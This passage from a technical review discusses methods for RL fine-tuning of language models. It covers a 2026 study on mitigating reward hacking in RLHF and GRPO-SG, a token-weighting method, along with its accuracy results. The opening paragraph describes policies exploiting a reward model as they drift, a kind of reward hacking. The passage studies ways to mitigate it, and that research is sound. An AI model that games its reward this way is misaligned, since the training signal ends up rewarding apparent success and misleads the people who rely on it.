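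Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later tried giving less weight to answers for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the training signal. This method does not use the policy's gradient norm. They confirmed that the reward model's accuracy falls towards chance (50%) as an ordinarily trained policy moves away from its starting point. Their method kept accuracy near 60%, but rewards still collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak. Their main comparison does not include the gradient norm penalty, and no independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

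### Limiting gradients token by token

Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) limit gradients differently in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*. They start from a SAM-style generalisation bound and approximate its worst-case loss by the training loss plus ρ times the gradient norm. Their derivation drops the terms that measure how far the policy that generated the answers and the policy being trained each are from an ideal policy that gives perfect solutions.

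The GRPO-SG method needs no second gradient. If a token has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the network's output scores has length between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). Unlikely tokens therefore produce the largest gradients. GRPO-SG gives each token a weight that rises with its output score, within fixed limits, so unlikely tokens have less influence.

A smaller gradient does not necessarily mean a flatter solution, because GRPO-SG's weights change the loss itself. Halving any loss, for example, halves its gradient without moving its optimum. Adding the same number to every output score also changes the weights, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Opazo found a similar weakness in a bound on relative flatness.

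GRPO-SG nevertheless improved average accuracy in every setting tested. The table compares it with GRPO and with AR, a simpler method that reduces the influence of unlikely tokens in proportion to their probability.

| Average accuracy | GRPO | AR | GRPO-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepScaleR data | 40.6% | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B, Open Reasoner-Zero data | 41.2% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
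| Logic puzzles, Qwen 2.5 3B | 42% | 52% | 63% |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 89% | 91% |
| Question answering with search, Qwen 2.5 3B | 13.8% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Question answering with search, Qwen 3 4B | 35.2% | 36.1% | 40.2% |

Gradient norms also fluctuated less and had fewer spikes with GRPO-SG. But AR, which isn't based on a flatness argument, achieved much of the gain on the logic puzzles, so limiting the influence of unlikely tokens may be enough to explain that gain. These experiments measured accuracy on tasks with checkable answers and did not test whether GRPO-SG prevents a policy from exploiting a faulty reward.
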